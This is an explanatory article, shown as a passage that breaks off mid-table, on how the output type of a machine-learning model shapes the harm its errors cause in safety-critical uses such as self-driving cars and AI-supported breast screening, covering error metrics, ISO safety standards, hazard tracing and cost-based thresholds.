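# How machine-learning task type shapes the consequences of errors in safety-critical systems

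## The five kinds of output and what counts as harm

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Its task type is the kind of output it is built to return. The five types are classification, which returns a label; detection, which returns a list of located objects; regression, which returns a number; segmentation, which returns a map of pixels; and generation, which returns new content such as a sentence or a route. Each type of output can be wrong in different ways. In a safety-critical system, where a failure can injure or kill people, the kind of error affects what the rest of the system does next.

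An output error is a difference between what the model returned and what it should have returned. It can cause a hazard, which is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car not braking for a person. A harm is an injury, a death or another loss serious enough to count as a safety matter. Many output errors never cause a hazard, and finding the ones that do requires tracing the effects of each error from the model through the rest of the system.

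### One road scene

For example, a car with a forward camera is approaching a junction with a stop sign on the right, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and another car waiting ahead. Engineers can set all five tasks on this one picture. *BDD100K* (2018), a public collection of 100,000 driving videos, similarly supports ten tasks on the same kind of footage, including image tagging, object detection, segmentation and imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy a driver.

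| Task type | Output for the scene | A low-stakes use of the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | "Stop sign", for the part of the picture around the sign | Sorting holiday photographs by subject |
| Detection | Boxes, each with a class and a score: pedestrian 0.91, car 0.97, stop sign 0.88 | Counting birds at a garden feeder |
| Regression | 30 metres to the car ahead | Estimating how long a download will take |
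| Segmentation | A class for every pixel: road, pavement, person, car, sky | Blurring the background of a video call |
| Generation | A written description of the scene, or a planned path through it | Suggesting a caption for a social-media post |

Only one label for the sign is correct, so a prediction is either right or wrong, even if some mistakes are more harmful than others.

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations from a large group of medical-imaging experts, treats image classification, detection and segmentation as classification of whole images, objects and pixels, respectively. A detection is correct if it has the right class and location, but location can be more or less accurate. The usual measure of location accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they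 cover together.

Suppose an annotator drew a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall around the pedestrian, and the detector returned a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6. If the shift is 20 pixels, they share 2,000 and cover 6,000, and the IoU falls to 0.33. Evaluators often require an IoU of at least 0.5. Under that rule, the box shifted by 10 pixels counts as correct, but the box shifted by 20 counts as two errors, a false detection where the box lies and a missed pedestrian where the person stands.

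In segmentation, each pixel's label is right or wrong, but the region the pixels form can be nearly right. Intersection over union (IoU) also measures how closely this region matches the true one. Semantic segmentation gives only the class of each pixel, so two pedestrians walking side by side may merge into one patch marked "person". Instance segmentation marks each pedestrian as a separate object.

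Regression has no sharp line between right and wrong outputs. If the true distance is 30 metres, an output of 30.4 metres is strictly an error, but probably a harmless one. The error has a size and a sign, and somebody has to decide how much error the system can tolerate.

Generated content often has no single correct version; many different sentences would describe the junction properly. A description can still fail through fabrication or omission. Fabrication adds content with no basis in the input or in fact, such as a green traffic light where there is none. Omission leaves out something important, such as the pedestrian. Either failure can occur in an otherwise accurate text, so a description is seldom entirely right or entirely wrong.

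### Counting the errors

A miss, or false negative, is something present that the model did not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is something the model reported that is not present. Suppose a set of frames from the junction contains 10 pedestrians and the detector returns 12 pedestrian boxes, of which 8 match a real person. It made 2 misses and 4 false alarms. Recall, the share of real pedestrians that the model found, is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Precision, the share of its reports that were correct, is 8 out of 12, or about 0.67. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the system acts on an output. A higher threshold usually removes some false alarms and adds some misses.

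A classifier that decides whether a picture contains a stop sign has true negatives, the pictures it correctly reports as having no sign. Detection has no true negatives, because nobody can count all the places where a detector correctly drew no box. Maier-Hein and colleagues point out that accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is therefore not a valid measure of a detector.

Using a measure designed for a different task can hide the error that matters most. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) lists the use of segmentation measures on detection problems as a common fault. For example, a frame might show two pedestrians, a near one covering 9,000 pixels and a distant one covering 1,000. A model that outlines the near one perfectly and misses the distant one has an IoU of 0.9 over all "person" pixels, but a recall of only 0.5 when counted in people.

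Planned paths raise a related problem. A path is a list of positions, so engineers can score it like a regression, using average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the model's path and the recorded path over all time steps. The tests of *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it returns a path, use a version of this measure that counts only the closest of six paths the model produces. The other five can be poor without affecting the score. The measure also treats the recorded path as the only right answer, although a driver at the junction could reasonably stop well short of the crossing or roll slowly up to it.

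Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, tried to repair this with human judgement. They collected 4,021 short recordings of rare situations from the driving logs of Waymo, the robotaxi company. For a critical moment in a recording, trained raters picked three possible five-second paths and scored each from 0 to 10. A model's path earns the full rating of a rated path if it stays within a tolerance of it, and a decaying share of that rating if it strays further:

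score = rating × 0.1^(d/τ − 1), for d greater than τ

Here d is the distance from the rated path and τ is the tolerance. The calculation uses the larger of the sideways and lengthways values of d/τ, then takes the highest score across the three rated paths. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the sideways tolerance three seconds ahead is 1 metre, so a path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 scores about 6.3 at that point.

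Among 19 submissions to their public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between displacement error and this score. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors, 2.8, yet scored well below most of the other models when measured against the raters' paths. HMVLM had a higher displacement error than many models but scored near the top. A builder choosing between the two by displacement error alone would have picked WayNet, the model the raters' judgements ranked lower.

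### Systems that chain tasks

Few real systems perform only one task. An object detector, for example, classifies each object and regresses the coordinates of its bounding box. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several driving models, including DriveVLM and Senna, that return both a description and a path.

Waymo's commercial cars chain more steps. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into objects and their meanings. A second, a vision-language model, handles rare scenes that need more interpretation, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks those paths. The checks cover the laws of physics, traffic rules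 and collision risk, according to Virgilio's *Esistono scorciatoie AI per la guida autonoma?*, an Italian news report. In such a chain, a model's downstream component, the part that acts on its output, is often another model. If the list of objects omits a pedestrian, the predictions and the path may therefore not account for that pedestrian either, unless another component compensates.

The format of an output does not determine its task type. *EMMA* (2024), a research model from Waymo, returns planned paths, detected objects and elements of the road layout all as text. A pedestrian's position written as text is still a detection, and the model can still miss a pedestrian or report one who isn't there. Models of this kind do sometimes overlook or invent objects, according to *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a journalist's article in Understanding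 AI.

Separate outputs make testing easier because engineers who know which objects a scene contains can check the system's list of objects directly, without having to infer an error from a strange manoeuvre. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a single undivided model is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. He has a commercial interest in that view, and the journalist who interviewed him suspects that Waymo's design differs less from its rivals' than either side admits, but the testing advantage holds either way.

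### Why a training loss does not measure harm

Training adjusts a model so as to lower its loss, a number for how far its outputs lie from the truth. If h(x) is the model's output for an input x, and y is the true answer, a common loss for regression is (h(x) − y)². The usual method, empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model with the lowest average loss L over the m training examples:

R(h) = (1/m) × the sum of L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

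Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, compared this method with a definition from the engineering literature: "safety is the reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events". Under this definition, an unwanted outcome is a harm only if its effect on people is severe enough. Risk is the expected severity of harm when people know the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty applies when they don't know the probabilities because they lack knowledge that could in principle be obtained. For example, engineers can estimate from tests how often a detector misses an ordinary pedestrian in daylight, but they have no comparable estimate for someone carrying a mattress across a road if neither the training data nor the tests included such a person.

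The loss compares a prediction with the truth and ignores both the harm an error causes and the situation in which it occurs. For the car 30 metres ahead, outputs of 33 and 27 both have a squared loss of 9, though the first may delay braking and the second may trigger it early. The loss is also 9 whether the car is crawling in a queue or travelling at motorway speed. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes such functions as "abstract measures of distance" and contrasts them with quantities such as loss of life. A loss that reflected harm to people might have to include the input x as well, because the same error can be harmful in some situations and trivial in others.

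Averaging removes more information. Suppose one model misclassifies 100 of 10,000 pictures, all of parking signs, and a second misclassifies 50, all of pedestrians. If each error has a loss of 1, the second model's average loss is half the first's, even though most people would consider its errors more dangerous.

There is also uncertainty, because the training examples may come from different conditions than those in which the model is used, a difference known as distribution shift. Even if they come from the right conditions, they may include almost no examples of the rare ones, where the model's output then depends on its built-in assumptions and hardly at all on evidence. Varshney adds that a low average error can be expected only over many cases, so when doctors use a diagnostic model on a handful of patients, the worst error matters more for those patients than the average.

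Better evaluation measures narrow the gap but don't close it. Maier-Hein and colleagues advise choosing a measure based on what the user needs, not on the loss used to train the model. Radiotherapy planning needs exact outlines, while cell tracking may need only the cells' centres, so two identical networks can need different measures. The raters in *WOD-E2E* started each path at 10 points and took off 2 for a safety violation and 1 for needless braking, with further deductions at their discretion when faults combined. This scale is sensible for ranking drivers' choices, but as a measure of harm it would make a collision about as bad as two instances of needless braking.

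### Consequential and low-consequence uses

Varshney sorts applications into two types. In Type A, model outputs support decisions that profoundly affect people's lives, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Type B applications are large in scale but low in consequence, such as a streaming service setting its video compression every few seconds, a web portal choosing its top story, or a transcription system classifying speech sounds. Type B developers usually have huge training and test sets and can run live experiments on millions of clicks, so the uncertainty about the harm from errors is small too. Varshney concludes that minimising average loss is enough for them. Type A developers often make few predictions, from data that may not represent the people concerned, and they need further measures, such as letting the model decline to answer.

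Classifying borderline cases takes some judgement. A spam filter that blocks an important email could eventually leave someone worse off, but Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count this as a safety issue because the consequence is delayed and hypothetical. They also add physical machines such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, which the Type A examples leave out and which have too many possible outcomes for anyone to list and evaluate in advance.

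Both divisions depend on how a system is used, not on its task type. Speech transcription is one of Varshney's Type B examples, but it can fall on either side. A wrong word in the captions of a comedy clip does little harm, while the same mistake in a doctor's dictated dose could injure a patient.

Driving also weakens the link between high consequences and scarce data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, which is data on the scale of a Type B application. Yet when Xu and colleagues searched about 6.4 million miles of driving logs for rare and difficult situations, an automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers cut that to about 0.03 per cent. A very large record of ordinary driving can therefore contain little evidence about the situations in which an error is most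 likely to hurt someone.

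## Tracing a wrong output to its consequence

Engineers can trace an output error to its consequence in five steps:

1. List the ways the output can be wrong.
2. Find what acts on it.
3. Ask how long there is to notice and correct the error.
4. Rate the outcome.
5. Decide which errors need a requirement.

These steps adapt the early stages of a functional safety assessment, the usual procedure for safety-critical equipment. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers identify hazards, estimate their likelihood and consequences, choose safeguards and write safety requirements before they design and test the system. With a learned model, the analysis has to begin with its outputs, because nobody can identify the possible errors by inspecting its millions of parameters.

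### Listing the errors

Six prompts cover most of the ways an output can be wrong: missing, extra, wrong value, wrong place, late and unstable over time. They resemble the guide words of a hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what would happen if each function gave too much, too little or nothing. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has used this method to study automated lane centring. The table applies the six prompts to the junction with the stop sign, the pedestrian and the car waiting 30 metres ahead.

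| Prompt | Classification | Detection | Regression | Segmentation | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | "No sign" for the stop sign | No box for the pedestrian | No distance returned | Pedestrian's pixels labelled "road" | Description omits the pedestrian |
| Extra | "Stop sign" for an advertisement | Box around a shadow | Distance to a car that isn't there | Patch of "person" on bare road | Description adds a green light |
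| Wrong value | "Speed limit" for the stop sign | Pedestrian boxed as a cyclist | 40 metres | Pavement labelled "road" | "The pedestrian is walking away" |
| Wrong place | Right label, attached to a side road's sign | Box a metre too near the kerb | Right distance, attached to a car in the next lane | Road edge drawn half a metre too far out | Path ends beyond the stop line |
| Late | Label arrives after the car has crossed the line | First box appears at 10 metres | 30 metres returned when the gap is 25 | Map shows the pedestrian still on the pavement | Path arrives after braking should have begun |
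| Unstable | Label flips between two signs | Box vanishes in alternate frames | 30, 36, then 27 metres | "Person" patch breaks up and re-forms | Path switches between stopping and rolling on |

Errors in the same row can differ in how easily other software can detect them. Software that requires a distance can detect when the number is missing and slow the car, but it can't detect a missing box this way because the output is the same as for an empty road.

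### What acts on the output, and how soon

In the car, a tracker might link the detector's boxes across successive frames, a planner might then decide whether to slow down, and the brakes would carry out the decision. Each component can absorb an error or pass it on, so an attack can fool the detector without changing how the car behaves.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) divides the path to a safety-related failure into steps. A cause, such as a training set with few people in dark clothes, leaves the model with an insufficiency. A triggering condition, such as a pedestrian in a black coat at dusk, exposes the insufficiency and produces an output error. The error leads to a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it well enough.

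The time available for compensation depends on the car's speed, its distance from the pedestrian and how hard it can brake. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and the pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 16 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the detector to find the pedestrian and the system to react. A camera that takes ten pictures a second gives the detector about 11 chances. At 30 kilometres per hour, there would be about 3 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour on a wet road, where the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, there would be about 0.4 seconds, or four pictures.

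So a single missed frame is usually harmless here, but a long run of them could be fatal. If a detector missed the pedestrian in one frame out of ten, and the misses were independent, the chance of 11 in a row would be one in 100 billion. But real misses cluster, because the black coat that hid the pedestrian in one frame is still there in the next. A detector that misses one pedestrian in every thousand throughout the approach loses only about 0.1 percentage points of average recall, but the car never brakes for that person. Burton therefore distinguishes scattered errors, which later processing can often filter out, from consecutive ones, which are harder to catch.

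He also notes that misses may be harder to catch in later processing than false alarms. The software can check a phantom box, for example by testing whether the object moves at a plausible speed. After a miss, it has nothing to check unless another sensor, such as radar, detects an object in the same place.

### Rating the outcome

Car engineers rate outcomes under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems when they malfunction. They rate a hazard together with a driving situation. The automotive consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a dark, winding country road; the same failure at noon would matter much less. Engineers then put the combination into a class on each of three scales, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* summarises:

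- Severity runs from S0, "No injuries", to S3, which covers life-threatening and fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0, "Incredible", to E4, "High probability".
- Controllability has four classes, from "Controllable in general" to "Difficult to control or uncontrollable", usually written C0 to C3.

Exposure is how often the situation occurs, such as driving near pedestrians, and does not depend on how often the model errs. The rating determines how much assurance the system needs against an error, so a low error rate does not justify lowering it. Controllability means control by the driver, so engineers cannot count the car's own electronics towards it.

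The three classes determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, the most demanding. Only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 gives D, and each step down on one scale generally lowers the level by one. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

Engineers might rate a missed pedestrian in city traffic as S3 and E4. If an alert driver can usually brake in time, controllability is C2 and the level is C. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, controllability becomes C3 and the level rises to D. For a phantom pedestrian that makes the car brake hard in front of other traffic, they might choose S2, E4 and C2, which gives level B. Without a driver to cut the braking short, controllability becomes C3 and the level rises to C.

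*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the French aviation, rail and car industries and their research partners, ranks the two errors in the same order. It rates a missed pedestrian as catastrophic, because the person could be injured, and a phantom one as "solely major", because it could lead to useless abrupt braking. These ratings are a sound starting point, but they can change with the situation. For example, missing a pedestrian in one frame at 80 metres may be harmless, while braking suddenly on a motorway with a lorry close behind could kill someone.

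### Deciding which errors need a requirement

An error needs its own requirement if it can cause a serious outcome and nothing downstream will reliably correct it in time. Burton considers "detect a pedestrian in the road" too vague to be a requirement. Engineers must define what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the function must detect one, how much of the body may be hidden, and how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe. In Burton's example, the function must detect each pedestrian within a critical range, in any sequence of N images, often enough and accurately enough to avoid a collision. Engineers must set values for N, the range and the permitted deviations, and can get some of them from the time calculation above.

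Burton then sets out causes and countermeasures for each class of error in a pedestrian detector. The table shows part of his analysis.

| Error | Possible cause | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Confidence scores that don't match the true chance of error | Rescaling the scores | None |
| Miss | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Training on deliberately altered images | Certificates that bound the changes the model can withstand |
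| Miss | An incomplete specification of what the model should learn | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensors |
| False alarm | Accidental correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set | Plausibility checks |
| False alarm | Distribution shift | None | Detecting inputs unlike the training data |

He also assigns measures of success. One measure for the training set is how much of the intended operating environment it covers. For most checks made during operation, the measure is diagnostic coverage, the share of a class of errors that the check catches. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a comparison with radar catches 90 per cent of those misses, one pedestrian in 10,000 is still missed. Where a filter catches most false alarms, engineers can tune the model to miss less, even though it will then raise more false alarms.

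Burton offers the table as an example and gives no measured coverage for any entry. The table is useful as a checklist, but each team would need its own evidence that a countermeasure works. The number of requirements can grow quickly even without machine learning. NHTSA derived 8 vehicle-level safety goals and 260 safety requirements for the accelerator control system of a hybrid car.

### From errors per picture to failures per hour

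Numerical requirements need a conversion between units, because machine-learning engineers usually report errors per picture or per object, while safety engineers count failures per hour of operation. Delseny and colleagues multiply the error rate by the number of obstacles the model has to recognise in an hour. They assume one obstacle a minute in a city and one an hour in the countryside. A model that fails on one obstacle in 1,000 would then fail 0.06 times an hour in the city, or about once every 17 hours, and once every 1,000 hours in the countryside.

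The National Academies committee describes a very large gap between the usual accuracy of machine learning and the requirements of safety-critical systems. An error rate of 5 per cent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a test in which a classifier names the object in a photograph, while critical subsystems can have failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first is per picture and engineers normally state the second per hour. Many ImageNet errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, also have no counterpart in driving.

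By the white paper's conversion, a model that encounters one obstacle a minute and has a 5 per cent error rate fails roughly three times an hour. To reach 10⁻⁹ failures an hour without help from the rest of the system, it could fail on no more than about one obstacle in 60 billion. The committee considers this gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports that George Pappas, the committee's chair, described safety filters and guardrails as the most immediate challenge.

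Even if a model were that reliable, proving it would be difficult. Learning theory provides generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model is likely to do in use than on its training data. Using a classic bound, Delseny and colleagues calculate that keeping this difference to about 10⁻⁵ for a fairly complex model would take at least 10¹⁵ training examples. One camera taking ten pictures a second would need about three million years to collect that many. Delseny and colleagues call the approach practically intractable, though researchers have proved tighter bounds in some cases.

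In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose using a bound on a classifier's error to calculate the probability of a hazard, then comparing that probability with a tolerable hazard rate. This would be stricter than current practice for conventional car software, for which ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development and does not call for explicit probability estimates. However, they concede that the best bounds they found were still orders of magnitude away from measured error, so the method could not produce a usable number in 2020.

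### Functions that fail without a fault

A detector can miss a pedestrian in a black coat even when the camera works and the software runs as written. ISO 26262 fits such cases poorly because it deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These may be in the specification, as when nobody required the car to recognise a person lying in the road, or in performance, as when the requirement exists but the model doesn't meet it at dusk.

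ISO 21448 extends the tracing procedure beyond broken parts to conditions that expose a working system's limits. According to Burton, it requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal, with testable targets. It also covers foreseeable misuse, which could include a driver who stops watching the road. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so engineers need a separate analysis for attacks on the system.

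ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It adds a causal model of AI errors, a way of classifying errors by their effect on safety, a method for deriving requirements, and guidance on data and on monitoring after release. It also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. Hazard and risk analysis still follows the older standards, because the severity of a missed pedestrian depends on the whole car and its surroundings.

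Builders should not expect ISO/PAS 8800 to give an acceptable miss rate, because ISO says applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on processes or products. Each project must therefore argue, with evidence, that its remaining risk is acceptable. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, and a project to revise ISO 21448 dates from October 2025, according to ISO's entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

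### One person detector in two uses

Suppose the same detector runs in a car's braking system and in an app that sorts holiday photographs. In both, it misses a person half hidden behind a parked vehicle. The first step gives the same result in each case, a missing bounding box, and the detector's recall on the same pictures is identical.

At the second step, the car's planner may continue without braking, while the app's sorting program leaves the picture out of the "people" album. The car has about a second to correct the error, but the owner of the photographs can find the picture years later. The error's severity may be S3 in the car. In the app it is S0, so the error needs no safety requirement, regardless of exposure and controllability. After a false alarm caused by a statue, the car may brake sharply, whereas the app puts the statue's picture in the wrong album.

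Changing the circumstances of one use can alter its rating without any change to the model. If the car drives through a car park at walking pace, there is more time to react and a collision would probably do less damage. If an alert driver supervises, controllability improves. The photo sorter could become safety-critical if a mountain rescue team used it to search thousands of drone pictures for a missing hiker, and volunteers looked only at the pictures it put in the "people" album. A miss could then leave the hiker undiscovered. If volunteers also checked the rejected pictures, they would have a chance to correct the error, but this would take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

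### Unknown errors and disputed ratings

The prompts can help an analyst identify a missing box as a possible error, but not every condition that would cause it. Delseny and colleagues do not resolve how to identify all the possible events or how to estimate the probability of each and the harm. Varshney's definition of safety includes this kind of uncertainty, and tracing the known errors does not remove it.

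Engineers can add a novelty detector, which warns when an input differs from the training data. They test it on objects they kept out of that data, such as an unusual vehicle. The result is reliable only if future novelties resemble the ones in the test, and the National Academies committee points out that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. ISO 21448 has one clause on the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios and another on activities once the vehicles are in use. Engineers should therefore add errors that first appear on the road to the list and trace them like any other.

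Ratings also depend on judgement. Teams can disagree about whether most drivers would brake in time, or whether a rear-end collision belongs in S2 or S3, and changing one class can move the final level from D to C. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) recommends a method and gives example results, which should help teams reach similar ratings. It covers only collision hazards from motion control in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes, so a team working on medical images or written driving instructions would find no directly comparable examples.

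Delseny and colleagues argue that the probability of a very rare event is best understood as a degree of belief, and that an analysis should state which interpretation of probability it uses. An estimate of one failure in a billion hours may look like a measurement even when it rests mainly on expert opinion.

Several teams can expose some of this disagreement by working separately and comparing their results. The National Academies committee suggests this for writing data requirements, and it would also work for severity and controllability. The committee also wants public test datasets that divide a task into scenarios and label each with how severe the harm could be. Developers would then have to keep the risk below a set limit across a range of assumptions about how common the scenarios are, so the result would depend less on any single estimate of exposure. The committee found few public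 datasets of any kind for safety-critical applications.

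## Classification: choosing which mistake to risk

Most classifiers return a score for each label, and somebody must choose the threshold. Moving it to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa, without improving the model. The right setting depends on how much harm each error causes, so knowing only that missing a pedestrian is worse than detecting one who isn't there is not enough to choose it.

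### The threshold that costs imply

Suppose a model gives a probability p that a patient is ill, and the clinic must decide whether to recall the patient for more tests. A recall is a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If each false alarm costs C_FP, the expected cost of recalling is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the clinic does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Recalling is the cheaper choice when

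(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this rule and credits the explanation to Charles Elkan, author of *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01, and the clinic should recall even a patient who is 98 per cent likely to be healthy.

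Only the ratio of the costs matters, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decision unchanged (LMU Munich lecture slides). The clinic therefore has to decide how many needless recalls it would accept to avoid one missed illness, but it does not have to put a price on a life. The formula assumes that correct decisions have no cost. If finding an ill patient does have a cost, C_FN is the extra cost of missing that patient rather than finding them.

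In a spam filter, by contrast, a false alarm is worse than a miss. A false alarm hides a real message, while a miss leaves a junk message in the inbox, which takes a second to delete. If hiding a real message is 19 times as bad as letting junk through, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95, so a message that is 90 per cent likely to be spam should still reach the inbox. If the user regularly checks the spam folder, a false alarm does less harm and the threshold can be lower.

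*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) applies the same formula to another low-stakes filter, weighting a false alarm from 1 to 50 times as heavily as a miss. Above a weight of 30, the threshold with the lowest weighted error on the validation data was 1, so the filter would have flagged nothing. For some weightings of the two errors, then, a model can be too weak to be useful at any threshold.

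The harm from a mistake can also differ from case to case. In a worked example from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, accepting a bad credit risk is first treated as five times as costly as rejecting a good one, so an applicant is labelled "bad" when the estimated probability of being bad exceeds about 0.17. The example then covers card fraud, where the cost of a mistake depends on the amount of each transaction. Similarly, a car that brakes for a possible pedestrian does almost no harm at walking pace but can create danger on a motorway, so a single threshold would be wrong in at least one of those situations. Builders can weigh the harm from errors in the same way when a model returns a number, such as a distance, although the size of the error then matters too.

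### Scores that match observed frequencies

The formula works only if the model's score is a real probability. A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 20 per cent of the patients who score 0.2 are ill. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) warns that without calibration the calculated threshold is no longer the best one.

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.005 to each of 1,000 patients, 30 of whom are ill. A miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, so the clinic sets its threshold at 0.01 and sends them all home. The 30 misses do as much harm as 2,970 false alarms, whereas recalling everyone would have caused only 970. The threshold was correct for that ratio of harms, but the scores were one-sixth of the actual rate of illness.

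The mix of training examples can cause this kind of mismatch. Because illness is rare, engineers may train a model on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. A calibrated score of 0.5 on that mix means the picture is as typical of ill people as of healthy ones. In a population where 0.6 per cent are ill, a patient with that score has a 0.6 per cent probability of illness, below the threshold of 1 per cent. If the clinic read the score as a 50 per cent probability, it would recall this patient needlessly.

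Engineers can use cases with known outcomes to rescale the scores so that they match the observed risks, or they can leave the scores alone, try many thresholds on those cases and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. Both methods need plenty of ill patients. Among 1,000 patients whose true risk is 1 per cent, about 10 will be ill, but chance could easily make it 7 or 13. Calibration is therefore hardest to check at low risks, which is where the threshold should be when missing an illness does far more harm than a false alarm.

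### When the condition is rare

In medicine, recall is usually called sensitivity. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears. Suppose a clinic screens 100,000 people, of whom 600 are ill, using a test with 80 per cent sensitivity and 98.5 per cent specificity. The test finds 480 of the ill people and misses 120. It also raises 1,491 false alarms among the 99,400 healthy people, so only 480 of its 1,971 alarms, or about 24 per cent, are true.

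The table compares this classifier with two policies that need no model. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 99.

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall nobody | 600 | 0 | 99.4% | 59,400 |
| Follow the classifier | 120 | 1,491 | 98.4% | 13,371 |
| Recall everybody | 0 | 99,400 | 0.6% | 99,400 |

Calling no one back for further tests gives the highest accuracy but misses every ill person. Using the classifier costs less than a quarter as much, even though three in four of its alarms are false.

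The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common the illness is. If only 60 of the 100,000 people were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 48 true alarms and 1,499 false ones, so about 3 per cent would be true. If 6,000 were ill, 77 per cent would be true. A team that tests its model on data with a high proportion of ill patients can therefore expect many more false alarms per true one when screening begins.

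### Breast screening with AI and radiologists

Those percentages are close to the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography, the X-ray examination used to screen for breast cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and helped them detect cancers.

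The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, so the trial shows that reading with AI was not unacceptably worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time if the two methods were equally sensitive. Higher sensitivity at the same specificity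 is also a real improvement, because moving a threshold alone could not produce it.

Some of these misses were not reading errors, because a tumour can grow after the examination. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which about 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers were false negatives that radiologists might have found sooner.

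MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, so none of these percentages describes the model alone. According to Larsen and colleagues, the model, Transpara version 1.7, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. One radiologist therefore still looked for any cancer that the model scored too low, and a healthy woman with a score of 10 got a second reading before anyone recalled her. MASAI provides no evidence that the same model could safely dismiss examinations without a radiologist.

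### A fixed threshold after an update

Larsen and colleagues also examined what happens when the manufacturer replaces the model, by running two versions of Transpara, 1.7 and 2.1, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations from 2009 to 2018. Radiologists had found cancer at 737 of these examinations, and another 200 were followed by an interval cancer.

| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
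|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Healthy women whom radiologists had recalled | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |
| All examinations | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |

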